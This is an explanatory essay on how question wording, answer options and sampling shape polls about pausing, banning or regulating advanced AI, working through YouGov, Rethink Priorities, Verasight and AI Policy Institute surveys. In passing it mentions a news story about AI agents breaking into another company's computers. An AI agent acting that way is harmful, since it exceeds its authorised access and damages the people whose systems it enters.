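# How question wording, answer options and choice of respondents shape polls on pausing AI and on who controls it

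## What a poll question about AI policy measures

A poll on AI policy measures what a sample of the public thinks governments and companies should do about artificial intelligence: leave developers free, hold them to rules, slow them down or stop them. Questions about stopping became common in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as quoted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Pollsters have since reported majorities both for pausing, slowing or banning advanced AI and for developing it under safety rules. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the questions. A percentage in favour of a pause measures support for the particular pause described, as worded in the question, over the other answers available.

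### Pausing, slowing and banning

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability, for a set time or until a condition is met. A slowdown lets development continue more slowly, under rules or an agreement. A ban legally prohibits developing some class of AI system. A ban that lifts once developers have shown that the system is safe works as a pause, even if the pollster calls it a ban.

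One bill can contain more than one of these. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill's summary and press release describe the banned systems differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. A machine that only equals a person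 fits the first description but not the second. A pollster testing the bill has to choose a description, because respondents who hear only the word "superintelligence" have to supply their own.

Most of the company leaders who want to go slower are not asking for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, but added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly says that progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown altogether, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Demis Hassabis,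 who heads Google DeepMind, has gone further than Amodei or Altman, saying he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. A poll question about a pause that offers only "support" and "oppose" as answers cannot capture that condition unless the pollster writes it in.

President Trump has resisted slowing down or regulating the AI industry. When asked about both in September, he replied that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he allowed that some guardrails were possible.

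The White House and several of the largest developers are on opposite sides over slowing AI, and both camps can use public opinion. A week after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) publicised a poll in its favour. In October, as midterm elections approached, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, presented the AP's own poll alongside the executives' calls for a slowdown and Trump's refusal. A legislator reading such numbers wants to know whether a vote for the bill would please constituents, and whether it would still please them after a year of advertisements about China. A single percentage can at best indicate whether the vote would please them now.

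### Concentration as a fear and as a remedy

Polls on AI also touch on concentration of control, where only a few actors decide how the most powerful AI is built and used. People in the debate use this idea in two opposite ways.

The fear is that power will gather in a few companies. Sanders warns against leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The commentator Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to Amodei's plan because of who would run it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow.

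When concentration is proposed as a remedy, it means placing control in one public or international body. The bill that Sanders presents as a check on oligarchs would create a single cabinet-level agency to monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence anywhere. Someone who objects to a company holding this much authority may or may not object to a government holding it.

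A respondent who says that too few people control AI has not said whether a federal agency or a treaty body should control it. Surveys suggest that people can object to concentrated control without trusting a public body to take over. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of polls mainly from the United States and Britain, found broad support for regulating AI but low trust in both technology companies and governments to do it well. To learn whether people would give control to a particular public body, pollsters have to ask about that body.

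### How a respondent produces an answer

People rarely have a finished opinion on AI policy before a pollster asks for one. In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering a survey question into four parts. The respondent interprets the question, recalls relevant information, uses it to form a judgement, and fits that judgement to the answers on offer.

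Suppose a poll asks, "Would you support or oppose a pause on the development of advanced AI?" The respondent must first decide whether "advanced AI" means the chatbot on a phone or a system that nobody has built yet, and whether the pause would apply to Chinese companies. The question may then bring to mind a news story about AI agents breaking into another company's computers, a cousin's lost job or a helpful medical answer. Most people hold several such considerations, and these conflict. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind at that moment, which would explain why the same person can give different answers a few months apart without any deep change of mind. A respondent who settles on something like "go carefully, with rules" is offered only "support" and "oppose", and picks the closer one.

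The pollster's choices affect every stage of answering a question. Wording affects what respondents think they are judging and what they remember while judging it. Answer options matter most when respondents choose a reply, but they also influence from the start which policies respondents think are worth considering. Question order works mainly through memory, since respondents who have just been asked about human extinction still have it in mind when they answer the next question.

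An earlier question can also remind respondents of a principle that affects their next answer. In a 1948 American survey, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send back the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when that question came first. When it came after a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, because fairness now seemed to require it. The equivalent for AI would be to ask whether China should halt its programme and then whether the United States should.

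### Forbidding, not allowing and agreeing

In the best-known wording experiment, published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" He asked another group the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, yet 75% of Americans would "not allow" such speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent", as quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. People with mild or mixed views tend to answer no whichever question they are asked.

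Rugg's comparison is a split-sample experiment, in which the researcher randomly gives respondents different wordings so that a difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording. Without random assignment, the group that heard "forbid" might have answered differently because it was more liberal than the other group.

If the pattern carries over to AI, more people would say that companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence than would say that the government should ban it. The size of this effect may vary between countries. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) took a different wording effect found in the United States, that of adding an appeal to freedom, and retested it in several countries. They found it in some countries but not in others, and attributed the difference to cultural values. An effect measured in the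 United States therefore needs to be tested again in Britain or Japan before anyone corrects a poll there for it.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the most extensive programme of such experiments, collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, they asked people to agree or disagree that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. Another random group was told the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. The two shares total 117%, so at least 17% of the public would have agreed with whichever statement they were given, even though the two contradict each other. This tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says is called acquiescence.

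Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, affects how much weight an agree/disagree result deserves. In a July 2023 poll reviewed by Dreksler and colleagues, 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. Some of that 82% probably reflects acquiescence. In a global survey from October 2022, 71% *disagreed* with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Acquiescence would have lowered that figure, so the 71% is stronger evidence that people think regulation is needed than the 82% is that voters distrust self-regulation by executives.

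Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of listing answers by asking what is the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When the list included "to think for themselves", about 62% chose it. When people had to answer in their own words, about 5% gave a similar answer. A list reminds people of things they value but would not have thought to mention, and it keeps the poll from recording answers that aren't on it. Something similar may happen with AI. In a January 2023 survey of Americans that let people answer that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good, 46% chose that answer, more than chose any other. Without that option, those people would have had to respond differently.

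### Answers from people without an opinion

Some respondents have no view on a question and answer it anyway. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), Philip Converse used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions at two-year intervals. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. Since opinion in the country as a whole had barely moved, Converse concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, made up on the spot when the interviewer asked.

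Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do hold real opinions, because someone whose opinion hasn't changed may interpret the question differently each time. Pollsters can address non-attitudes by making it easy to answer "don't know", but a vague question needs to be reworded. Questions about "advanced AI" are prone to both problems.

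Nobody can hold a prior opinion of a law that does not exist, so any opinion people give on an invented law must be formed in response to the question. George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed, and about a third gave an opinion. That share dropped sharply when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on the matter. Those who gave one seem to have guessed from the name what the act might be and judged that, so their answers were not entirely random.

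This matters for polls about named AI bills, which few respondents can have read. Their answers still have some value. A voter who has never heard of the Sanders–Casar bill may have long distrusted technology companies, and their answer to a question about the bill will reflect both that distrust and their reaction to a one-paragraph description. A legislator can learn little from either about whether the voter wants a cabinet-level agency.

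### What the margin of error covers

Newspapers usually print one measure of uncertainty with a poll. Suppose that a pollster draws 1,000 people at random and half of them support a pause. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3.1 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in every 100 would come within 3.1 points of the figure for the whole population. A bigger sample narrows the margin, but slowly: halving it takes four times as many people. Comparisons inside a poll are less precise. If the pollster splits the 1,000 into two random halves to test two wordings, the margin on the difference between them is about 6.2 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance, while one as large as Rugg's could not.

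The margin-of-error formula measures only random sampling error. If Rugg had interviewed a million people, the margin would have shrunk to almost nothing, but "forbid" and "not allow" would still have given different answers. The formula also leaves out the effects of a missing answer option, an earlier question that put respondents in a certain mood, or a third of the sample judging a law from its name.

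The margin of error also depends on random selection, which many polls on AI don't use. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for pay. A probability panel consists of people recruited by random selection from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. Pollsters correct both kinds by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting works for traits that the pollster has measured, but people who join online panels may also be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling. If that affects their views of AI, matching on age and schooling doesn't remove the error. Many people invited to join probability panels refuse, so those panels have a milder version of the same problem. A margin of "plus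 or minus 3 points" on an opt-in survey therefore assumes that, after weighting, the people who signed up answer as a random sample would have.

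## The six-month pause question in several wordings

Over twelve days in April 2023, two polling organisations asked Americans about the same proposal in four different wordings, and support ranged from 51% to 69%. The proposal, from an open letter published the previous month, was a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers have long since built and replaced the systems the signatories wanted to hold back, so the figures are now of historical interest. But one of the pollsters assigned its wordings at random, which makes this the best-documented case of how wording affects support for a pause.

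### Four wordings

YouGov (2023), an online polling company, ran the first of these polls on 3 April, with a sample of 20,810 US adults. It told respondents about an open letter, signed by "more than 1,000 technology leaders", that asked researchers worldwide to stop work on "certain large-scale AI systems" for six months or more because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In total, 69% supported a pause, 41% strongly and 28% somewhat.

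The wording is vague about what would be paused and who would pause it. "Some kinds of AI development" could mean training the largest models or putting chatbots into schools. The question also left out the letter's threshold, GPT-4. Because the letter called on researchers, a respondent could reasonably picture companies agreeing among themselves to pause, without a law.

The more obvious complaint was that the question cited a thousand supporters and no opponents. YouGov tested whether this mattered in a second survey, from 7 to 11 April, which randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to three versions of the question. One group got only the final sentence, which asked whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause. The second got the original wording, including the letter. The third got the original wording plus a reply from critics that the letter "overstated risks" and threatened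 research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society".

The think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own version of the question on 14 April, with estimates based on 2,444 adults. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, explain that they wanted to reduce demand effects, which occur when respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants. They therefore said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders".

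| Survey (April 2023) | What respondents heard first | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders for, "other" leaders against | 51% | 25% | 24% |

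Other accounts of the experiment, including the one by Elsey and Moss, give the lowest level of support as 58%, one percentage point higher than in YouGov's article. The difference is probably due to rounding.

### The randomised comparison

Support for the pause rose from 57% to 61% when respondents heard about the letter, and hearing from the critics as well lowered it by 1 point. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

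That is a fair reading of the estimates, but the experiment was small. Each group had about 333 people, so the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 333) ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 points. The true effect of the letter could plausibly lie anywhere from a 3-point loss of support to an 11-point gain. Weighting widens the range further, because a few heavily weighted people can swing a result. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 people three years later, it published a margin of 3.8 points after adjusting for weights, where the simple formula gives 3.0. If weighting cost the 2023 experiment as much precision, the margin on the difference was between 9 and 10 points. An effect of 5 or 6 points, enough to turn a 48% minority into a majority, could easily have gone unnoticed.

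The company could have measured these differences much more precisely by dividing its first sample of 20,810 among the three wordings. The simple margin of error on each difference would then have been about 1.6 points.

Earlier in the survey, all respondents, including those told nothing about the letter, had judged how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years. They had also considered nine possible causes, such as nuclear weapons, a pandemic, AI and an alien invasion. A phrase about "profound risks" may add little for someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about the end of humanity. The experiment measured the letter's effect in that setting, and the effect may be larger among people who are asked about a pause without those earlier questions.

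YouGov has some evidence that question order mattered little, though for a different question. In the first poll, it asked the pause question before asking how concerned people were about AI ending the human race. In the second, it reversed the order. The share at least somewhat concerned was 46% both times. But both questionnaires mentioned AI's dangers or human extinction before asking about concern, so the match doesn't show how people would answer without those reminders.

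### The other 17 points

The highest and lowest figures in the table are 18 points apart. Wording doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, although the question with 69% support cited only supporters of the letter and the Rethink Priorities question, with 51%, cited both sides. Support fell from 69% in the first YouGov poll to 61% in the group in the second that heard identical words. It was 60% in the group that also heard about the critics, which is 9 points above the Rethink Priorities figure. Only the 1-point difference from adding the critics comes from a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

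The question was worded identically in both polls, so wording cannot explain the 8-point fall. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, since the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, or nearer 7 after allowing for weighting. But the polls differed in several other ways. The first had three questions, and the one before the pause question asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. The second began with a question about human extinction in general. The first poll covered US adults, while the second covered only citizens. Several days of news also separated the polls, which may matter most, since YouGov notes that it ran the first shortly after the letter appeared. Whatever the cause, the fall was twice as large as the change produced by adding the letter in the experiment.

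Elsey and Moss suggest that their "somewhat more neutral framing" may be responsible for the 9-point drop to 51%. The framing may well account for some of the drop, but they also recruited their respondents from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. YouGov had used its own opt-in panel, choosing members to match a random sample from a large government survey.

The answer options differed too. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 20% chose a neutral option and another 4% answered "don't know". YouGov offered only degrees of support and opposition and "not sure". A neutral option can draw many people. In Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, a January 2024 survey on the pace of AI that gave both sides' arguments, 29% took neither side. But in the Rethink Priorities survey, the neutral option seems to have mostly replaced "not sure",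 since 24% took no side, compared with 20% in YouGov's balanced version. Opposition was also 5 points higher in the Rethink Priorities survey, which a neutral option would not by itself produce.

The two organisations also adjusted their samples differently. YouGov weighted its second survey by traits including age, education, party and past vote. Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method for estimating what a population thinks from a sample that doesn't resemble it. They first fitted a model that predicts support for each combination of traits, such as college-educated women of a certain age, income and party in Ohio. Then they averaged the predictions according to how many such people live in the country:

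national support = Σ (people in group × predicted support in group) ÷ Σ (people in group).

Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the country, and 45% of graduates and 55% of everyone else favour a pause. The raw sample shows 49% support, and correcting for the share of graduates raises that to 51%. When there are thousands of combinations of traits, many contain one respondent or none, so the model estimates support in those from similar groups.

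Elsey and Moss reweighted their results to account for how often people use the internet, and the estimates barely changed, so the adjustment method is unlikely to explain the 9-point gap. The sample, which consisted of people willing to answer a five-minute survey for 75 pence, could still explain it.

### Naming supporters and opponents

The introduction to the original question combined who signed, what they wanted and what they feared, so the 4-point rise reflects their combined effect. One respondent may have moved towards support because technology leaders had signed, another because the word "humanity" was alarming, and a third may have moved away on learning that the pause was meant to be worldwide. To separate the effect of endorsement from that of alarm, a pollster would need one random group that hears about the signatories without their fears and another that hears the fears without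 the signatories. Each group would need roughly 2,350 people, more than twice the entire second YouGov sample, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 4-point effect.

There is even less evidence on how the description of opponents affects answers. YouGov's balanced version had more than a thousand "technology leaders" on one side and unnamed "critics", whom respondents may have pictured as anyone, on the other. The Rethink Priorities version had "some" leaders on one side and "other" leaders on the other. Its sides were more evenly matched, and support was lower. Perhaps people without a settled view treat a split among experts as a reason to hold back. That is a reasonable guess, but neither organisation gave the two versions to random halves of one sample, so the difference in support could also come from any of the other causes already described.

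No version of the question named an individual. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and naming Musk might have divided respondents by party in a way that "technology leaders" did not. Elsey and Moss found that support for the pause did not differ by party, but that Democrats were more favourable than Republicans or independents to a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. They suggest that respondents may have imagined a pause that the industry imposed on itself. If so, leaving out who would enforce the pause may have raised support more than citing the signatories did, at least among Republicans.

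People's answers were related to their other views of AI and to how often they used it. Elsey and Moss found that people were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely, and that those who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. In all three groups of the experiment, YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure.

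People can have a view on a pause without caring much about it. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and Elsey and Moss cautioned that people might give "pseudo-opinions" when asked about such a new subject. The 41% who told YouGov that they strongly supported a pause would not necessarily change their vote over it.

### A pause that lasts until the rules are ready

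From 30 July to 4 August 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 US adults about a temporary pause on AI systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". The question attributed the idea to "some experts". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

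Verasight's respondents were judging a different proposal from YouGov's, so a result close to YouGov's 69% doesn't show that public opinion had hardly changed. YouGov asked about a six-month pause, which would end on a known date regardless of what had been done by then. Verasight asked about a pause that would last until regulations were strong enough, without specifying who would decide that. That pause would be shorter than the one in the 2023 letter if Congress passed a law within weeks, and it would work as a ban if Congress never agreed on one.

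A person could consistently support the six-month pause and oppose Verasight's if they think researchers need a breathing space but distrust federal regulators. Someone who thinks six months is too short to achieve anything, but wants binding rules before machines outperform people, would oppose the six-month pause and support Verasight's. The questions also cover different systems. Respondents have to guess what "some kinds of AI development" includes, while most people in 2025 would have thought that systems able to "outperform humans at most tasks" were still in the future, and stopping a future system doesn't take away anything its opponents already use.

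The condition itself probably attracts support. When YouGov asked in spring 2026 how much AI should be regulated, 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. Many people who want stronger rules but have no strong feelings about a pause would find it natural to agree to one that lasts until the rules arrive. Verasight did not offer them the rules without a pause. When AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* offered a similar choice, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Verasight's 67% is therefore good evidence of support for a pause combined with rules, but weaker evidence of support for stopping development in itself.

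The headline on Verasight's page omits the condition and describes the systems only as "more powerful". Anyone who read only the headline could take the result as support for halting the next chatbot upgrade.

Verasight also recruits differently, finding some of its panel through random samples of addresses and random text messages and the rest through online targeting. Its panel therefore falls between a probability panel and an opt-in one, so even the 2-point difference from the 2023 result has more than one possible cause.

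### The nearest thing to a repeat

In its survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov repeated two questions from its first 2023 poll, on whether AI will become more intelligent than people and whether it might end the human race. Concern about extinction was almost unchanged at 45%. The published results include no question about a pause, though YouGov left 55 of the survey's questions unreported. Concern about extinction is a poor guide to support for a pause, because in April 2023 that support fell by 8 points between two polls while concern did not move.

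The closest counterpart from 2026 is the poll on the Sanders–Casar bill by the polling firm Data for Progress. The firm described the bill to more than 1,300 likely voters in September, and Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Like Verasight's pause, the one in the bill would last until rules were in place, but respondents had to give a single answer on both the pause and the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence.

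The 2023, 2025 and 2026 polls can't show a trend in support for a six-month pause because they asked about different proposals. In 2023, 69% supported a six-month halt; in 2025, 67% supported a halt of unknown length; and in 2026, 68% supported a law that included a permanent ban. Opposition was 13%, 16% and 25%, but those figures aren't comparable either, so they don't establish a growing backlash. The 2026 poll also surveyed likely voters, who tend to have firmer opinions than adults in general. Only 7% of them took no side on the bill, compared with 18% on the original question. To measure a trend, a pollster would need to ask the 2023 question again, in the same words and in a similar survey.

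## A ban against no rules, and the same ban against safety standards

When likely voters in the United States had to choose between temporarily banning more powerful AI and not regulating AI at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the same voters had to choose between that ban and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Both results come from a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American non-profit that does research and polling on AI policy. The choice between a ban and standards let respondents ask for rules without a pause, an option Verasight's respondents did not have a year earlier.

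### Three policies in pairs

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and overall results of every question.

Under "no regulation", AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements". Responsibility for illegal activity "would fall on users of AI models", and the companies that make the models would face no further rules.

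Under the ban, it would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence". Companies could build them only after "more research has been conducted to prove that these systems would be safe".

The standards, which the questionnaire calls "regulatory guardrails", would require developers to adopt "safety measures and security standards" for their most advanced models. The guardrails would have to address extreme risks, including AI "being used to create bioweapons" and AI "evading human control".

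This ban works as a pause, but AIPI's report calls it "an outright ban", which makes the 21% seem to refer to a harsher policy than the one respondents read about. The pause is still broad, because it would have stopped the next, stronger version of any leading chatbot as well as superintelligence.

AIPI also put local data centres through three similar pairings.

| Choice offered | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
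|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| Standards or ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| Data centres with guardrails or with no AI rules | Guardrails, 73% | No AI rules, 6% | 20% |
| No new data centres or data centres with no AI rules | No data centres, 57% | No AI rules, 21% | 22% |
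| Data centres with guardrails or no new data centres | Guardrails, 47% | No data centres, 38% | 15% |

AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks the results down by group, lists 1,007 respondents for each of the six questions. Everyone therefore answered every pairing, so the 42-point fall in support for the AI ban cannot come from a difference between samples. At least 42% of respondents chose the ban in one question but not in another.

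The alternative offered also affected whether support for the ban differed by gender or by education. When the alternative was no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban, while people with and without a college degree chose it equally often (63%). When the alternative was safety standards, men and women chose the ban equally often (21%), but 25% of people without a degree chose it, compared with 13% of graduates.

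### Reconstructing people's first choices

AIPI did not ask people which of the three policies they liked best, and its crosstabs don't show how people who gave one answer replied to the other questions. But the three pairings are enough to estimate which policy people liked best. The estimate below is a reconstruction, not an AIPI result.

Start by dropping the people who were not sure and recalculating each result among those who chose:

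- standards over no regulation: 78 ÷ (78 + 8) = 90.7%
- ban over no regulation: 63 ÷ (63 + 17) = 78.8%
- ban over standards: 21 ÷ (21 + 66) = 24.1%

Next, assume that standards are nobody's last choice. Anyone who prefers no regulation to standards must then like no regulation best, because the ban has to rank below standards for that person. That group is 100 − 90.7 = 9.3%. For the same reason, anyone who prefers the ban to standards must like the ban best, which gives 24.1%. Everyone else puts standards first:

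100 − 9.3 − 24.1 = 66.6%.

First choices are therefore about 67% for standards, 24% for the ban and 9% for no regulation. When the only alternative is no regulation, 79% choose the ban. They include the 24% who like the ban best and another 55% (78.8 − 24.1) who like standards best and the ban second. So about seven in ten of those who choose the ban over no regulation would rather have standards.

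Some people might well rank standards last. For example, a voter may think that official standards would give dangerous models a seal of approval, and so prefer a ban, or failing that no rules at all. The calculation above subtracts such people twice, because they vote against standards in both pairings, so 67% is the lowest estimate of the share whose first choice is standards. If all of the 9.3% who prefer no regulation to standards ranked standards last, that share would be 76%.

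Dropping unsure respondents is the more worrying step, because it treats them as if they would have divided like everyone else and bases the three percentages on slightly different people. But standards stay ahead even when they are included. Of all respondents, 22% did not choose standards over no regulation, and 34% did not choose standards over the ban. Even if those groups did not overlap, 44% chose standards both times, while at most 21% chose the ban both times. AIPI's 4.2-point margin of error is too small to reverse that lead.

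### The same pairings in January 2025

AIPI had asked 1,228 respondents about similar pairings 17 months earlier. According to AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), the ban beat no regulation by 48% to 18%, "safety mandates" beat the ban by 58% to 20%, and mandates beat no regulation by 73% to 7%. The same reconstruction makes mandates the first choice of 66%, the ban of 26% and no regulation of 9%, almost exactly as in 2026.

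Support for a ban over no regulation rose by 15 points between the two polls, but much of that rise came from a fall in the share who were not sure, from 34% to 19%. Among people who made a choice, the ban's share rose from 73% to 79%. Even this smaller rise may not reflect a change of mind, because AIPI had also switched to polling likely voters and now described the banned systems as "more powerful" than existing ones instead of "larger".

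The 2025 mandates were much stricter than the 2026 standards. A company could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that the company had properly accounted for extreme risks. The 2026 standards included no board or certification. Yet the share preferring regulation to the ban was nearly the same, at 74% of those who chose between the two in 2025 and 76% in 2026. Two surveys so far apart can't show that the board made no difference, but the result is what one would expect if many people chose "regulate it, don't stop it" without weighing the details.

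Transformer, the news site that first published the 2025 poll, concluded in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* that, without guardrails, the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than let it go unchecked. That goes further than the poll supports, because the ban covered only systems larger than those in existence, and the 48% who chose it were not a majority.

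### A ban that holds up better

Support for banning new local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails rather than data centres with no AI rules. Both questions described the ban in the same words: new data centres "would not be allowed to be built in your community". The local ban kept two-thirds of its support, compared with one-third for the ban on more powerful AI. People who oppose a local data centre seem more likely to oppose it whatever the rules than people who oppose more powerful AI. For these figures, the reconstruction gives first choices of about 48% for data centres with guardrails, 45% for no data centres and 8% for data centres with no AI rules.

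The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says in its press release on these results, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, that a data centre wins "majority support" once it has guardrails. But only 47% chose the data centre with guardrails over no data centre. The 73% majority comes from the pairing in which both options allow data centres, so respondents who wanted none had to pick one anyway or say they were not sure.

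It is also hard to tell what persuaded people. The guardrails "could include" safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs. A town council deciding on a building permit could offer few of these, and none of them deals with a data centre's noise, water use or electricity use.

A plain question produced less opposition than either of AIPI's. When Navigator Research asked Americans in December 2025 about building a data centre in their community, 36% were in favour, 32% were against and 32% were unsure. Opposition may have grown in the six months between the surveys, and the samples differed. But Navigator also found that most people had heard little about data centres, so the description in a question could easily shape their answers.

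### The 82% who want control demonstrated first

In the June 2026 survey, 82% agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before demonstrating that they can control them, and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, this is also a pause, because nobody may build such systems until a condition is met. Yet 66% of the same sample preferred standards to a ban with a similar condition. At least 48% must have given both answers (82 + 66 − 100 = 48).

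Those people need not be contradicting themselves. The statement covers only systems smarter than humans, while the ban covers anything stronger than today's models. The ban is also a legal prohibition, whereas the statement is about what companies should not do, and Rugg's experiment found people more reluctant to forbid something than to say they would not allow it. Acquiescence probably raised the 82% as well. Because the standards are supposed to stop AI from evading human control, a voter who wants proof that AI can be controlled could reasonably think the standards already require it.

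AIPI's report cites proponents of regulation who say that keeping AI under human control "remains an unsolved problem" in the systems where failure would matter most. If the standards demand guardrails that nobody knows how to build, a strict regulator would have to refuse those systems, and the standards would work much like the ban. A lenient regulator might accept a written safety plan and stop nothing. Respondents had to guess how strict the regulator would be. The 66% to 21% result is good evidence that people prefer binding rules to a general halt, but it doesn't show how many would want to stop a particular system that failed to meet the rules.

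### Whether support for oversight survives rewording

AIPI's report claims that "support for oversight persists across question framings". It bases this on eight questions, in which 59% to 78% of respondents favoured oversight.

AIPI's eight questions describe different policies, whereas a test of framing would change only the wording. The 78% favored mandatory standards over no regulation. The 59% favored having government experts test models for national-security risks, which the question presents as a collaboration with the companies. The other six questions were about formal reviews, compulsory tests, and standards led by the government instead of by companies. The 19-point range therefore mixes the effects of the policy, the alternative and the arguments. The report's methodology section mentions "split-sample experiments", but according to the AIPI crosstabs, nearly all respondents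 answered each of these questions.

Two of the eight questions are close to being the same question in different words. A formal safety review before release got 65% support and 19% opposition when it was presented as a single proposal with an argument on each side. It won by 68% to 20% when the alternative was "light-touch oversight" and the wording included a comparison to the approval of new drugs. A bill requiring safety tests before release got 71% support. These similar figures are decent evidence that the majority for checking models in advance does not depend on one phrase, although the same people answered all three questions and may have wanted to be consistent. Neither opposition nor the lighter alternative got more than 24% in any of the eight.

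The three central pairings of standards, ban and no regulation contain no counterarguments, although the report says AIPI presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". That is true only of the single proposals, where critics warn about red tape or slower innovation. The description of the standards lists two dangers that almost everyone wants to prevent, bioweapons and AI that escapes control, but mentions no drawbacks, while the description of the ban mentions no dangers. Some of the standards' 45-point lead may come from the word "bioweapons". AIPI could have tested this by giving the ban the same stated aims for a random half of the sample.

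Trade-offs might matter too. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, found in March 2026 that people wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026).

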